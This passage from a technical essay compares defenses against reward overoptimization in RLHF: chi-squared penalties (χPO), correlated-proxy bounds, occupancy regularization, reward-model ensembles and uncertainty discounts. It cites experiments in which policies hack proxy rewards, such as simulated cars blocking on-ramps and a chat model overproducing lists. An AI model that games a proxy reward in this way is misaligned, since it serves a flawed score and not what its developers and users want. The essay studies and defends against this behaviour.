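The coefficient is 1/0.299, or about 3.3, for a policy that always gives the good summary and 1,000 for one that always gives the broken summary. Learning how good the second policy is therefore takes far more data.

Let ε be the typical error in the learned reward difference between two responses from the reference policy. Huang and colleagues show, by the same Cauchy-Schwarz argument as before, that the error under another policy π is at most about ε·√C(π). A bound on how far the trained policy falls short of some comparison policy must add the errors under both. The comparison policy's coverage is fixed, but the trained policy's coverage depends on which responses the learned reward overrates. Without further protection, the data must therefore cover every policy that training might produce. Theorists call this all-policy coverage, and earlier work found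 that PPO and related KL-regularized methods need it.

A chi-squared penalty removes the trained policy's coverage from the bound. The error grows with the square root of χ² and the penalty grows with χ², so the difference ε·√(1 + χ²) − β·χ² can't exceed roughly ε + ε²/β. The only coverage left in the bound is that of the comparison policy, called single-policy coverage. A KL penalty can't cancel the error this way because χ² can be very large while KL is tiny.

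To put this into practice, Huang and colleagues changed one line of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Under a KL penalty, a response's reward equals β·log w plus a constant, and DPO substitutes this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. Their method, χPO, substitutes β·(w + log w) instead, which corresponds to a penalty of β·(χ²/2 + KL). The KL term is included because chi-squared alone can push probabilities to exactly zero, where the link between the ratio w and reward no longer holds.

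If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy's density ratio is at most about 1 + R/β under the mixed penalty, compared with exp(R/β) under KL. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are 11 and about 22,000.

The main guarantee covers every comparison policy π′ at once. With n comparisons and a well-chosen β, the true reward of χPO's policy falls short of that of π′ by at most a constant times

R·e^(2R)·√(C(π′)·log M / n),

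with high probability, where M is the number of candidate reward functions. The best β depends on quantities a developer doesn't know. A β proportional to 1/√n needs no knowledge of coverage, but C(π′) then appears in the bound without its square root.

This comes much closer to reward conservatism than the KL penalty does. Its penalty grows where comparisons are scarce, and β shrinks as they accumulate. But the theory assumes that the comparisons come from the reference policy, which was only partly true for Stiennon and colleagues. It also assumes that the candidate reward functions include the true one, so it covers errors due to limited data but not lasting flaws, such as a reward model's inability to represent what people want. Finally, it assumes that preferences fit the Bradley-Terry formula. Huang and colleagues prove that when no set of scores can represent the preferences, single-policy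 coverage is not enough for any algorithm.

The χPO paper compares KL regularization with its own penalty in an example with four responses. A safe response has reference probability 1/2 and reward 0.5. Two rare responses have probability 1/(2n) each, with rewards of 1 and 0. The fourth response also has reward 0. With n = 1,000 comparisons, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare response appears, in which case the data can't show which of them is good. If the learner guesses wrong, the KL-regularized policy at β = 0.072 gives the worthless rare response half the time and earns 0.25. With χPO's penalty at the same β, the policy gives that response 0.4% of the time and the safe one 98.9% of the time, and earns 0.49.

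A KL penalty with β doubled would also do fairly well here, earning 0.47, so this small example doesn't show that KL fails at every setting. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate example to prove that it does.

### The summarization experiment

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, starting from a version of Pythia 1B already trained to write summaries. GPT-4o judged how often the results beat a baseline. The figures are averages over three runs, and an epoch is one pass through the data:

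| β | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO tolerates bad settings much better. With a weak penalty and four epochs, DPO's summaries almost never win, while χPO's still win about half the time. At the standard setting of β = 0.05 and one epoch, however, the two methods are within the noise of each other, and this is also the best result for each. Part of χPO's advantage elsewhere must come from its stronger penalty at the same β, since its policies stayed much closer to the reference in KL too. The experiment supports chi-squared as protection against overtraining or too small a β. It doesn't show that a well-tuned KL penalty leaves much true reward unclaimed.

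### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

χPO assumes that more data would eventually reveal the true reward. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, allow the proxy to be permanently wrong and require only that it correlates with the true reward on the reference policy's behavior. A proxy is r-correlated if that correlation is r, for some r above 0. Reward hacking, in their definition, occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference does. Outside the reference policy's usual behavior, the two rewards can differ by any amount.

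Let Ũ and Ṽ be the proxy and true rewards, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference. Their main theorem says

E_π[Ṽ] ≥ (1/r)·(E_π[Ũ] − √((1 − r²)·χ²)).

The proof is again Cauchy-Schwarz. The quantity Ũ − r·Ṽ has mean 0 and variance 1 − r² under the reference, so its average under π is at most √((1 − r²)·χ²), and rearranging gives the theorem. Multiplying through by the proxy's standard deviation σ_U turns the right side into a training objective,

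E_π[U] − λ·√χ², with λ = σ_U·√(1 − r²).

This formula sets the penalty's weight according to the quality of the proxy, a rule the KL penalty lacks. The weight is zero when the correlation is perfect and increases as the correlation weakens.

In the three-summary example, r is 0.94 and λ is 0.16. The resulting policy gives the good summary 96% of the time and the broken one 4%, for a true reward of 1.92. The theorem guarantees at least 1.83, while the KL bound never guaranteed more than 1.35.

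A proxy with a correlation of 0.94 can still be hackable. The correlation r is also hard to estimate, because it depends heavily on rare responses. A sample of 500 reference responses would probably miss the broken summary. The measured correlation would then be exactly 1, λ would be 0, and the policy would always give the broken summary. A second moment requires a weaker condition on the tail than an exponential moment does, but estimating r still requires finding the rare failures.

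If the right side is positive, the true reward must be higher than the reference policy's, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the right side can be positive.

### Penalizing the states an agent reaches

Laidlaw and colleagues mostly tested agents that act over many steps, where a small change in each action can lead to very different states. In their glucose simulator, a policy gives insulin to a patient with diabetes, and the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference at each step stays close to it in its actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

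They therefore penalize differences in the occupancy measure, which is the distribution of states an agent visits and actions it takes there, and call the method Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO). No formula gives this distribution directly, so they train a second network to tell the trained policy's behavior from the reference policy's and use its output to estimate the density ratio. Penalizing occupancy is equivalent to penalizing actions for a chatbot giving a single response, but they expect the two penalties to differ for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

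The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions | χ², actions | KL, occupancy | χ², occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic lockdowns | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
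| Glucose monitoring | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | same as actions |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. In the traffic simulator, for instance, self-driving cars trained for average speed without a penalty blocked highway on-ramps, which let traffic already on the highway move freely. Changing what the penalty measures mattered more than changing the divergence. In the pandemic and glucose simulators, penalties on occupancy improved on the reference policy, while penalties on actions brought no real improvement. Replacing KL with chi-squared made a large difference only in the gridworld. In a variant of the pandemic test that penalized only the states visited, KL did slightly better than chi-squared, at −10.24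 against −10.68.

For language models, the evidence for chi-squared is weak. The RLHF test used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. Results under the two divergences differed by 0.13, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs, although results varied less under chi-squared. Laidlaw and colleagues also chose the best penalty weights using the true reward, which a developer can't do.

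### The worst reward with a given correlation

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, make the same setting into a game against an adversary. The adversary may choose any true reward that has correlation r with the proxy, and the policy maximizes the worst result. In rescaled units, the worst case is

r·E_π[Ũ] − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − E_π[Ũ]²).

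The new term, E_π[Ũ]², reduces the penalty. Part of the policy's movement away from the reference follows the proxy, and the correlation already determines that part's effect on true reward, so the adversary can exploit only the rest. For the three summaries, the best policy under this objective has a guaranteed true reward of 1.97, which equals its actual true reward.

Liu and colleagues also found a weakness in ORPO. Its second network got too little training to estimate density ratios accurately, so policies still visited states and actions that the reference never did. Training that network for longer reduced such visits. Across traffic, pandemic, glucose and RLHF tests, their own method had the best worst-case reward and stayed competitive on true reward. The worst-case result is unsurprising because the method trains directly for the worst case, but the comparable true rewards suggest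 that the extra caution did little to hurt performance.

The method still needs a value for r. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case reward. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. The adversary may choose implausible rewards, as it could under KL. To limit this, one version of the method requires the true reward to be a weighted sum of known features, such as commute time and acceleration. This version loses some of its advantage when the true reward depends on features that the designer left out.

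### The defense from statistical theory

Theorists studying how much data learning requires have found an advantage in KL's shape. Suppose the score for a policy is its true reward minus the KL penalty, E[V] − β·KL(π‖π_ref). By the exact solution derived earlier, the policy trained on the proxy then loses

β·KL(π_U‖π_V),

where π_U and π_V are the best policies for the proxy and for the true reward. When the error is small, this is about Var(X)/(2β), with the variance taken over the policy's responses. Halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter. Without a penalty, the loss usually shrinks only in proportion to the error.

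This curvature speeds up learning. The squared error of a learned reward typically falls in proportion to 1/n, so the penalized loss does too. Getting the loss below ε takes on the order of 1/(βε) samples, instead of 1/ε². For ε = 0.01 and β = 0.1, that is 1,000 samples instead of 10,000, ignoring constants.

Coverage still matters, however, because the variance is taken over the trained policy's responses. In *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) combine the KL penalty with an explicit discount for uncertainty and reach the fast rate when the data cover only the best penalized policy. Earlier proofs of the fast rate without a discount required data covering every policy. Zhao, Ji and colleagues also prove that the number of samples must grow in proportion to the best policy's coverage coefficient,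 here its largest density ratio.

Zhao and colleagues need no discount or coverage condition for chi-squared and other strongly convex penalties. They explain that such a penalty keeps both the best policy and the learned one close to the reference, so accuracy on reference responses is enough.

A discount isn't necessary under KL either. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) obtain the fast rate using the estimated rewards as they are, again with coverage of only one policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy that is optimal under the penalty can have a density ratio above exp(1/β), so every candidate is covered to some degree. But the bound on the loss also contains exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 3 × 10^14 at β = 0.03. The result therefore gives little assurance that the penalty can replace explicit caution at the values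 of β common in RLHF.

*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) gives nearly exact limits on the loss in the simplest setting, where the learner estimates each response's reward separately. With S prompts, A responses, coverage coefficient C and n samples, the paper's discounted method has a loss of about S·A·C/(βn) when the KL penalty's weight β is above √(S·A·C/n). Below that value, the loss is about √(S·A·C/n), whatever β is. No method can do much better in either range. At β = 0.1, the faster S·A·C/(βn) rate therefore requires roughly 100·S·A·C samples. A language model has far too many possible responses for this to be feasible unless its reward model generalizes from one response to another.

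The same pattern holds for the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), which mainly penalizes a policy for dropping responses the reference gives. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) again uses an explicit discount to get the fast rate from single-policy coverage, and the slow rate returns when the penalty is weak.

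The adjustment can reverse direction when the learner collects new comparisons as it trains. One of two algorithms in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a response a bonus for uncertainty, as K-learning does. The total loss then grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, for KL and for a broad family of other divergences.

All these fast rates concern the penalized score, which subtracts a penalty for distance from the reference. A policy can maximize this score and still earn much less true reward than it could. For the three summaries at β = 1, the policy that maximizes the penalized score under the true reward earns 1.54 out of a possible 2. A smaller β brings the penalized score closer to true reward, but Ji and colleagues show that, with a fixed amount of data, the fast rate is lost once β is small enough.

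## The view that reward uncertainty must be modelled explicitly

Several of the methods that reach the fast rate combine a KL penalty with an explicit discount for uncertainty. Some researchers think the discount should provide most of the conservatism. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out that KL regularization doesn't directly address reward errors, and that developers want a policy to move away from the reference when they can be confident of an improvement. Training needs an estimate of how wrong each reward might be to distinguish confident improvements from doubtful ones.

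### The stated reward as evidence

An early version of this idea appears in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), in which an engineer, Alice, writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target. She expects dirt and grass, so her reward favors short routes that stay off the grass. She doesn't think of lava, so the value her reward assigns to it is arbitrary. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight through the lava. The paper proposes that the robot treat the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants, given the environment she had in mind.

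Let φ be a list of a route's features, such as how many squares of each terrain it crosses, and let the true reward be w·φ for unknown weights w. Alice writes proxy weights w̃. A robot that optimizes them in the training environment has average features φ̃. The model assumes that Alice tends to choose proxies that produce behavior she likes in that environment:

P(w̃ | w) = exp(k·w·φ̃) / Z(w),

where k measures her skill at designing rewards and Z(w) sums the numerator over every proxy she could have written. Bayes' rule then gives

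P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w)·exp(k·w·φ̃) / Z(w).

Unlike π_ref, P(w) is a prior over rewards. No route in the training environment crosses lava, so the lava entry of φ̃ is zero for every proxy, and the lava weight drops out of the numerator and Z(w). If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the lava weight equals its prior. Alice's reward narrows the posterior for the dirt and grass weights, because changing those weights would have changed the robot's route.

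Computing Z(w) exactly requires solving a planning problem for every possible proxy, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either sample some proxies or treat the proxy's behavior as k expert demonstrations.

The robot must then plan cautiously, because maximizing the expected reward would use only the average weights and ignore the uncertainty. It draws several sets of weights from the posterior and looks for the route with the best worst-case reward across them. In an initial comparison, taking the worst case separately at each step was much more reliable than taking it once for the whole route, because with the per-step method a single draw with a low weight for lava is enough to keep the robot away.

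Finding the worst case across sampled reward functions also requires a common zero point. Adding a constant to all the rewards under one sample changes no preference, but it can stop that sample from ever being the worst case. The best of the three fixes tested set the reward of the average training behavior to zero under every sample. The worst-case reading of the KL penalty has a similar baseline, because its adversary cannot lower the reference policy's average reward.

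The main test used a gridworld called Lavaland. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while test maps also had 5% lava. The researchers counted how many runs entered the lava. When the cautious robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, it reliably avoided the lava. In a harder version, it received 50 noisy measurements of each square and no lava indicator. It still did about as well when Alice's reward was a linear function of those measurements. When her reward depended on a classifier that recognized only dirt, grass and target, every method did worse, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

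A KL penalty would make a robot cautious about different things. Suppose the reference policy is a robot trained without lava on Alice's reward. If that robot drives through lava on the test map, copying it incurs no penalty, while a detour does. The penalty also discourages a dirt shortcut that the reference seldom takes, although nobody doubts the value of dirt. Inverse reward design makes the robot cautious only where it lacks evidence about the reward, so it avoids the lava but can still take the shortcut.

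The method still depends on its prior. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the set of possible true rewards can be wider than the set of proxies a designer might write, but the set still has to contain something close to the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used linear rewards and concede that probably no linear reward would fit if Lavaland encoded terrain as color values.

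### From one stated reward to several reward models

In RLHF, labelers' comparisons take the place of Alice's reward. Many reward functions fit the same comparisons about equally well but differ on text unlike anything the labelers read. A reward-model ensemble is a rough way to sample those functions.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, usually trained five reward models on identical data. Only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples differed. The researchers combined the scores in three ways:

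- The mean of the scores, which isn't conservative, since one inflated score can still raise it.
- The minimum, which prevents overestimation as long as one member does not overestimate the response.
- The mean minus λ times the variance, which lowers the score when the members disagree.

The ensemble therefore captures only the uncertainty that comes from varying the random seed. Eisenstein and colleagues increased what the seed could change by pretraining five language models from scratch with different seeds and training five reward models from each. The 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out summary comparisons, but two models with different pretraining usually chose different winners from the same 16 summaries. Held-out accuracy did not reflect how much the models differed on the highest-scoring responses, which are the ones that optimization selects.

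A Bayesian last layer needs only one network. The network turns a response into a list of numbers z, and the reward is θ·z. Instead of one estimate of θ, the method keeps a Gaussian distribution over its possible values. In the version tested in *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods by researchers at ETH Zurich, the standard deviation of a response's reward is

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z),

where H starts from the prior's precision and grows with each comparison, in the direction in which the two responses differ. If the prior precision is 1 and z has length 1, u is 1 in a direction that no comparison has tested. After 99 comparisons that each differ by one unit in that direction, it falls to 0.1. Only the last layer is uncertain, so the method cannot register doubt about a property that z fails to represent. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) extends the uncertainty to LoRA adapters,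 small sets of trainable weights added throughout a network. It fits a Gaussian after ordinary training and penalizes rewards that have a wide spread.

Some reward models output a distribution for each response, and its width can reflect disagreement among raters rather than uncertainty about whether the reward is correct. In *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, Dorka (2024) trained a model to predict the quantiles of people's ratings, so a response that half of the raters love and half hate gets a wide distribution. This width represents aleatoric uncertainty, the variation that remains however much data a developer collects. The model doesn't estimate epistemic uncertainty. Lowering the reward for responses with wide distributions therefore protects people from responses that some of them would hate, which may be worth doing, but it doesn't account for possible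 errors in the reward.

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, separate disagreement among people from uncertainty in the reward models themselves. Each model predicts a mean and a variance for qualities such as helpfulness and coherence, and the variance represents disagreement among people. They train three such models and use the largest gap between the models' scores to represent the second kind of uncertainty.

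*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) learns a Gaussian over reward for each response from ordinary comparisons, and defines a response's uncertainty as the average overlap between its Gaussian and those of other responses. This measure was higher for math, law, Chinese and Japanese than for ordinary chat, whereas a five-member ensemble gave nearly the same uncertainty in every domain. However, overlap falls as a score moves away from the others. In the three-summary example, suppose the plain and good summaries have standard deviations of 0.5, and the broken one has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. The overlaps with responses from the reference are then 0.88 for the plain summary, 0.72 for the good one and 0.31 for the broken one, so the broken summary would receive the smallest discount even though it is the most overrated.

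### The pessimistic effective reward

Hahami and colleagues derive the usual ways of combining an ensemble from a single worst-case problem. Averaging exp(r/β) over an uncertain reward r gave a bonus for uncertainty. To get a discount, they let an adversary replace the estimated distribution p(r) for a response with another distribution Q, at a price of α for each nat of KL between them:

r̃ = min over Q of {E_Q[r] + α·KL(Q‖p)}.

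The solution again uses the fact that KL is never negative. Let C = E_p[exp(−r/α)] and Q*(r) = p(r)·exp(−r/α)/C. Expanding KL(Q‖Q*) gives

E_Q[r] + α·KL(Q‖p) = −α·log C + α·KL(Q‖Q*).

The right side is smallest when Q = Q*, so

r̃ = −α·log E_p[exp(−r/α)].

Hahami and colleagues set α equal to β, which makes this −β·log E[exp(−r/β)]. For a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average is exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and therefore

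r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β).

This is the mean-minus-variance rule with λ = 1/(2β). When α is very large, the penalty keeps the adversary from changing anything, and r̃ becomes the mean. When α approaches zero, the penalty almost disappears, and r̃ becomes the lowest score in the ensemble. With K members, r̃ never exceeds that lowest score by more than α·log K.

Hahami and colleagues illustrate the formula with ten reward models, eight of which give a response a high score and two a low one. Suppose the response is the broken summary, and it gets eight scores of 5 and two of 0. The mean and variance are then both 4.

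| α | Adversary's weight on the two low scores | Effective reward | Mean minus variance/(2α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29% | 3.78 | 3.80 |
| 2 | 75% | 2.65 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 97% | 1.58 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 99.98% | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 0.16 | −16.00 |

The Gaussian formula works well when the discount is small, but at α = 0.1 it gives −16, even though no member scored the summary below 0.

If all ten models score the other two summaries correctly, the exact formula does very well. At β = 0.5, the policy trained on the single score of 5 has a true reward of 0.87. Using the ensemble's mean raises this to 1.55, and using the effective reward at α = 0.5 raises it to 1.76, about what an entirely accurate reward would give. At β = 0.1, using the mean gives a true reward of almost zero, because the broken summary's score of 4 is still the highest. Using the effective reward gives nearly 2, the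 maximum.

When α = β, the policy multiplies a response's reference probability by the harmonic mean of exp(r/β) over the ensemble. A harmonic mean stays close to the smallest values being averaged. If two of ten members give a response the same low score, its weight is at most five times what it would be if all ten gave that score.

Dorka uses a closely related rule, the average of −exp(−λr), which ranks responses in the same order when λ = 1/α. The two rules can still produce different policies, because training under a KL penalty depends on the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order.

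### Why β and α are separate choices

Because β limits movement and α sets the discount for uncertainty, a developer could want free movement and strong caution, or the reverse.

Setting α equal to β can also work against a cautious developer. A larger β covers larger reward errors in the worst-case reading of the KL penalty, but a larger α weakens the adversary in Hahami and colleagues' formula. If a developer who distrusts the reward model raises β from 0.1 to 1 and keeps α equal to it, the discount for a standard deviation of 0.5 would fall from 1.25 to 0.125.

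In one PPO run, Coste and colleagues set λ = 0.1 and β = 0.01, whereas λ = 1/(2β) would be 50. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely chosen λ may compensate for inaccurate estimates of uncertainty. For that to explain the 500-fold difference, the ensemble's standard deviation would have to be about 22 times too large. More likely, a good α in that experiment wasn't close to β.

### When the uncertainty has a heavy tail

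If the distribution of a response's possible rewards has a heavy lower tail, E[exp(−r/α)] is infinite and the effective reward is −∞, so the policy would never give that response, however good it probably is. For heavy-tailed uncertainty, Hahami and colleagues recommend a rule based on quantiles, such as CVaR, the average over the worst part of the distribution, which requires only a finite mean. For the ten scores above, the average of the worst 40% is 2.5.

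Catastrophic Goodhart concerns a different tail, that of reward errors across responses. An ensemble helps there if its members make different errors, but not if they all make the same ones. Suppose five members have independent errors that each exceed x with probability x^(−3). One member's error exceeds 10 once in a thousand responses, but all five exceed 10 only once in 10^15. The minimum of the five errors still follows a power law, with exponent 15, so Kwa and colleagues' theorem still applies in principle, but a policy would have much more trouble finding responses that exploit the ensemble.

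### Whether the uncertainty estimates can be trusted

Discounting reward for uncertainty is useful only if the uncertainty estimate is accurate. Bradley-Terry training makes accurate estimates harder to get because its zero point is arbitrary, so each reward model in an ensemble can add its own constant to every score for a prompt. The minimum score may then always come from the model with the lowest constant, which reduces the ensemble to a single model. Eisenstein and colleagues solve this by adding a small training penalty that keeps the scores centered on zero. A standard label also doesn't record how confident the labeler was, so choices made with 51% and 99% confidence look identical. Hahami and colleagues suggest collecting the labeler's confidence and training with the Brier score, which rewards accurate probabilities.

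*RewardUQ* tested calibration by grouping predicted preferences and comparing each group's average with how often people actually preferred the response. The expected calibration error was below 0.1 for each method shown, and the error in the confidence bounds was below 0.01. But the second measure penalises only bounds that are too narrow, so a model that gave every prediction a range from 0 to 1 would score perfectly. When the researchers also rewarded confident correct predictions, no method was best in every setting. Bayesian last layers did best in most settings, but starting from a network already trained as a reward model mattered more than the choice of method.

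Both measures average over the test comparisons, so a flaw that affects one comparison in a thousand can add at most 0.001 to the expected error, even if the model is completely wrong about it. Optimization may then make that flaw common, so good calibration before training is weak evidence about the responses given afterwards. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) cites earlier work by Gleave and Irving in which separate linear heads on a shared network greatly improved calibration, but the improvement was only weakly related to performance on summarization.

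Small ensembles add sampling error. Hahami and colleagues put the relative error of a variance estimated from five members at about 71%. Reducing it to 10% would take about 200 members. For ensembles of three to ten, they still prefer the mean-minus-variance rule, because samples that small give even less information about the rest of the distribution's shape. Small ensembles can also miss uncommon low scores. If one in five possible members would give the broken summary a low score, an ensemble of five has a 33% chance of containing no such member.

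### Errors that every member shares

Ensembles cannot detect a mistake that all their members make. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat model against an ensemble of reward models from different pretraining runs, and about half of its answers were lists. Only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, and they were almost equally common among preferred and rejected answers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They expect dropout-based estimates to have the same weakness.

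Adding ensemble members trained on the same comparisons may not help. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes reward hacking as making decisions with a misspecified model. If the network can't represent a reward that matches what people want, all the members can converge on the same wrong one.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) look for unfamiliar responses instead of disagreement. They train a small network to predict a reward model's internal activations on ordinary responses from the language model. The network's prediction error tends to be large on unusual text, and they subtract a multiple of it from the reward. They object that constraining the whole distribution of responses penalizes all unusual ones equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them.

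Tests of the method used best-of-N sampling. On grade-school math problems, choosing by reward alone reached 79.3% accuracy at its best N but fell to 71.5% at N = 512. With the discount, accuracy at N = 512 was 81.1%. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, the reward alone ended at 1.7%, the combination at 11.0% and the familiarity measure alone at 22.1%. Using the reward model made results worse in that last test, so a larger discount was bound to help.

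The predictor is not trained on human comparisons. It learns which responses are typical of the language model, much as the KL penalty relies on which responses are typical of the reference policy. This could catch an error shared by a whole ensemble, but typicality is evidence about the reward only if the reward model is more accurate on typical responses.

### Excessive caution and cost

Cautious planning also avoids good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. They suggest asking the designer about such cases, which in RLHF would mean collecting comparisons where reward uncertainty is high.

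The minimum rule is especially conservative, and increasingly so as the ensemble grows. If members' scores for a response are Gaussian, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 100 is 2.51 below. Adding reward models therefore increases the discount, even though it makes the estimate of the mean more accurate. Subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean avoids this growth in the discount, but the developer has to choose the coefficient.

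Five full reward models take about five times as much computation to run as one. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) objects to the extra memory and computation, even for ensembles of LoRA adapters. Separate heads on one network, or a Bayesian last layer, need much less of both, but they share nearly all their weights, which leaves less room for disagreement. Pretraining each ensemble member separately gives more variety but requires the most computation.

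### The three tests of reward conservatism

An explicit discount can grow where the reward is less certain, as the first test requires. The Bayesian last layer does this only for differences that its features represent, and an ensemble does it only where its members disagree.

The second test is whether caution fades as the reward becomes known. In the calculation above, 1,000 comparisons reduce the uncertainty from 1 to about 0.03. Discounts based on disagreement among people or on unfamiliarity to the language model do not shrink this way.

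For the third test, Buckman and colleagues' bound allows a direct comparison with the KL penalty, which guaranteed a shortfall of at most 0.69 for the three summaries at β = 1. Suppose training uses the minimum of the ten scores and no KL penalty. The broken summary then scores 0, so nothing is overrated and the guaranteed shortfall is zero. But if all ten models give it 5, the minimum is also 5, and the bound allows a shortfall of 2, which the policy reaches by always giving the broken summary. Even then, a KL penalty with β = 1 would limit that summary to 3.5% of responses, because the penalty depends on how rare the summary is under the reference policy.

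## Whether the penalty or an ensemble reduces overoptimization in training experiments

To observe overoptimization, researchers need a measure of true reward for thousands of responses at many stages of training. Collecting it from people would be very expensive, so most researchers use the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the true reward. The gold model labels pairs of responses, and a smaller reward model, the proxy, learns from those labels. A policy then trains on the proxy while the gold model scores its responses, so researchers can see where the proxy is wrong.

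In these experiments, the KL penalty has mainly the same effect as early stopping. Ensembles reduce overoptimization more, but they barely reduce some kinds of reward hacking.

### Gold reward against distance

Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI set up the standard version of this experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. The researchers then optimized against each proxy by best-of-N sampling and by PPO, almost always without a KL penalty.

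Gold reward rose at first and later fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL from the starting policy, they fitted

best-of-N sampling: gold reward = d·(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d·(a − b·log d).

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, a describes the early gains and b describes how fast reward errors reduce them. Under best-of-N sampling, gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak.

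Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000. It still fitted when they checked it up to N = 60,000, a KL of about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

The fall in gold reward rules out the simplest kind of error. If errors were Gaussian and independent of a Gaussian true reward, the expected true reward of a response would rise in a straight line with its proxy score, with slope

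Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

More optimization would then always help, but by less than the proxy score suggests. Gao and colleagues attribute overoptimization mostly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy trained only on cases where longer answers were better may keep rewarding length after it stops being useful.

The best-of-N fit is also hard to reconcile with Gaussian errors of any kind. Proxy reward grew roughly in proportion to d at large distances, so the fit implies a reward error that eventually grows with d², which is the KL. Gaussian errors can add at most σ·√(2·KL) to the average score, so either the errors have a heavier tail or the curve must flatten somewhere beyond the distances tested.

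Better reward models delayed the fall in gold reward. As the proxy reward model got larger, the coefficient b shrank smoothly, and under reinforcement learning the coefficient a hardly changed. Training on more comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000, since proxies trained on fewer did little better than chance. One pass over four times as much data improved gold reward, but four passes over the same data did not.

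Under the reinforcement learning formula, the best KL at which to stop is very sensitive to b. If a is three times b, the peak is at about 55 nats, and lowering b by a tenth moves it to about 106 nats. A developer therefore can't work out how far to let the policy move from a rough idea of how good the reward model is.

### What the KL penalty added

Gao and colleagues varied β in one set of runs, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL, runs with a penalty had a higher proxy reward than runs without one, but the same gold reward. The penalty's only effect on gold reward was to make it level off earlier, so it acted like early stopping.

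The extra proxy reward is expected, because the exact solution π* has the highest average proxy reward of any policy at its KL. In this experiment, though, all of the extra reward was error. A penalty that made the policy cautious about the reward should have reduced the average error at a given KL by limiting the probability of responses whose scores were least reliable, but the average error was larger.

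The setup also favored the penalty because the labeled pairs came from the policy before optimization, when reference probability should most accurately indicate where the proxy is unreliable.

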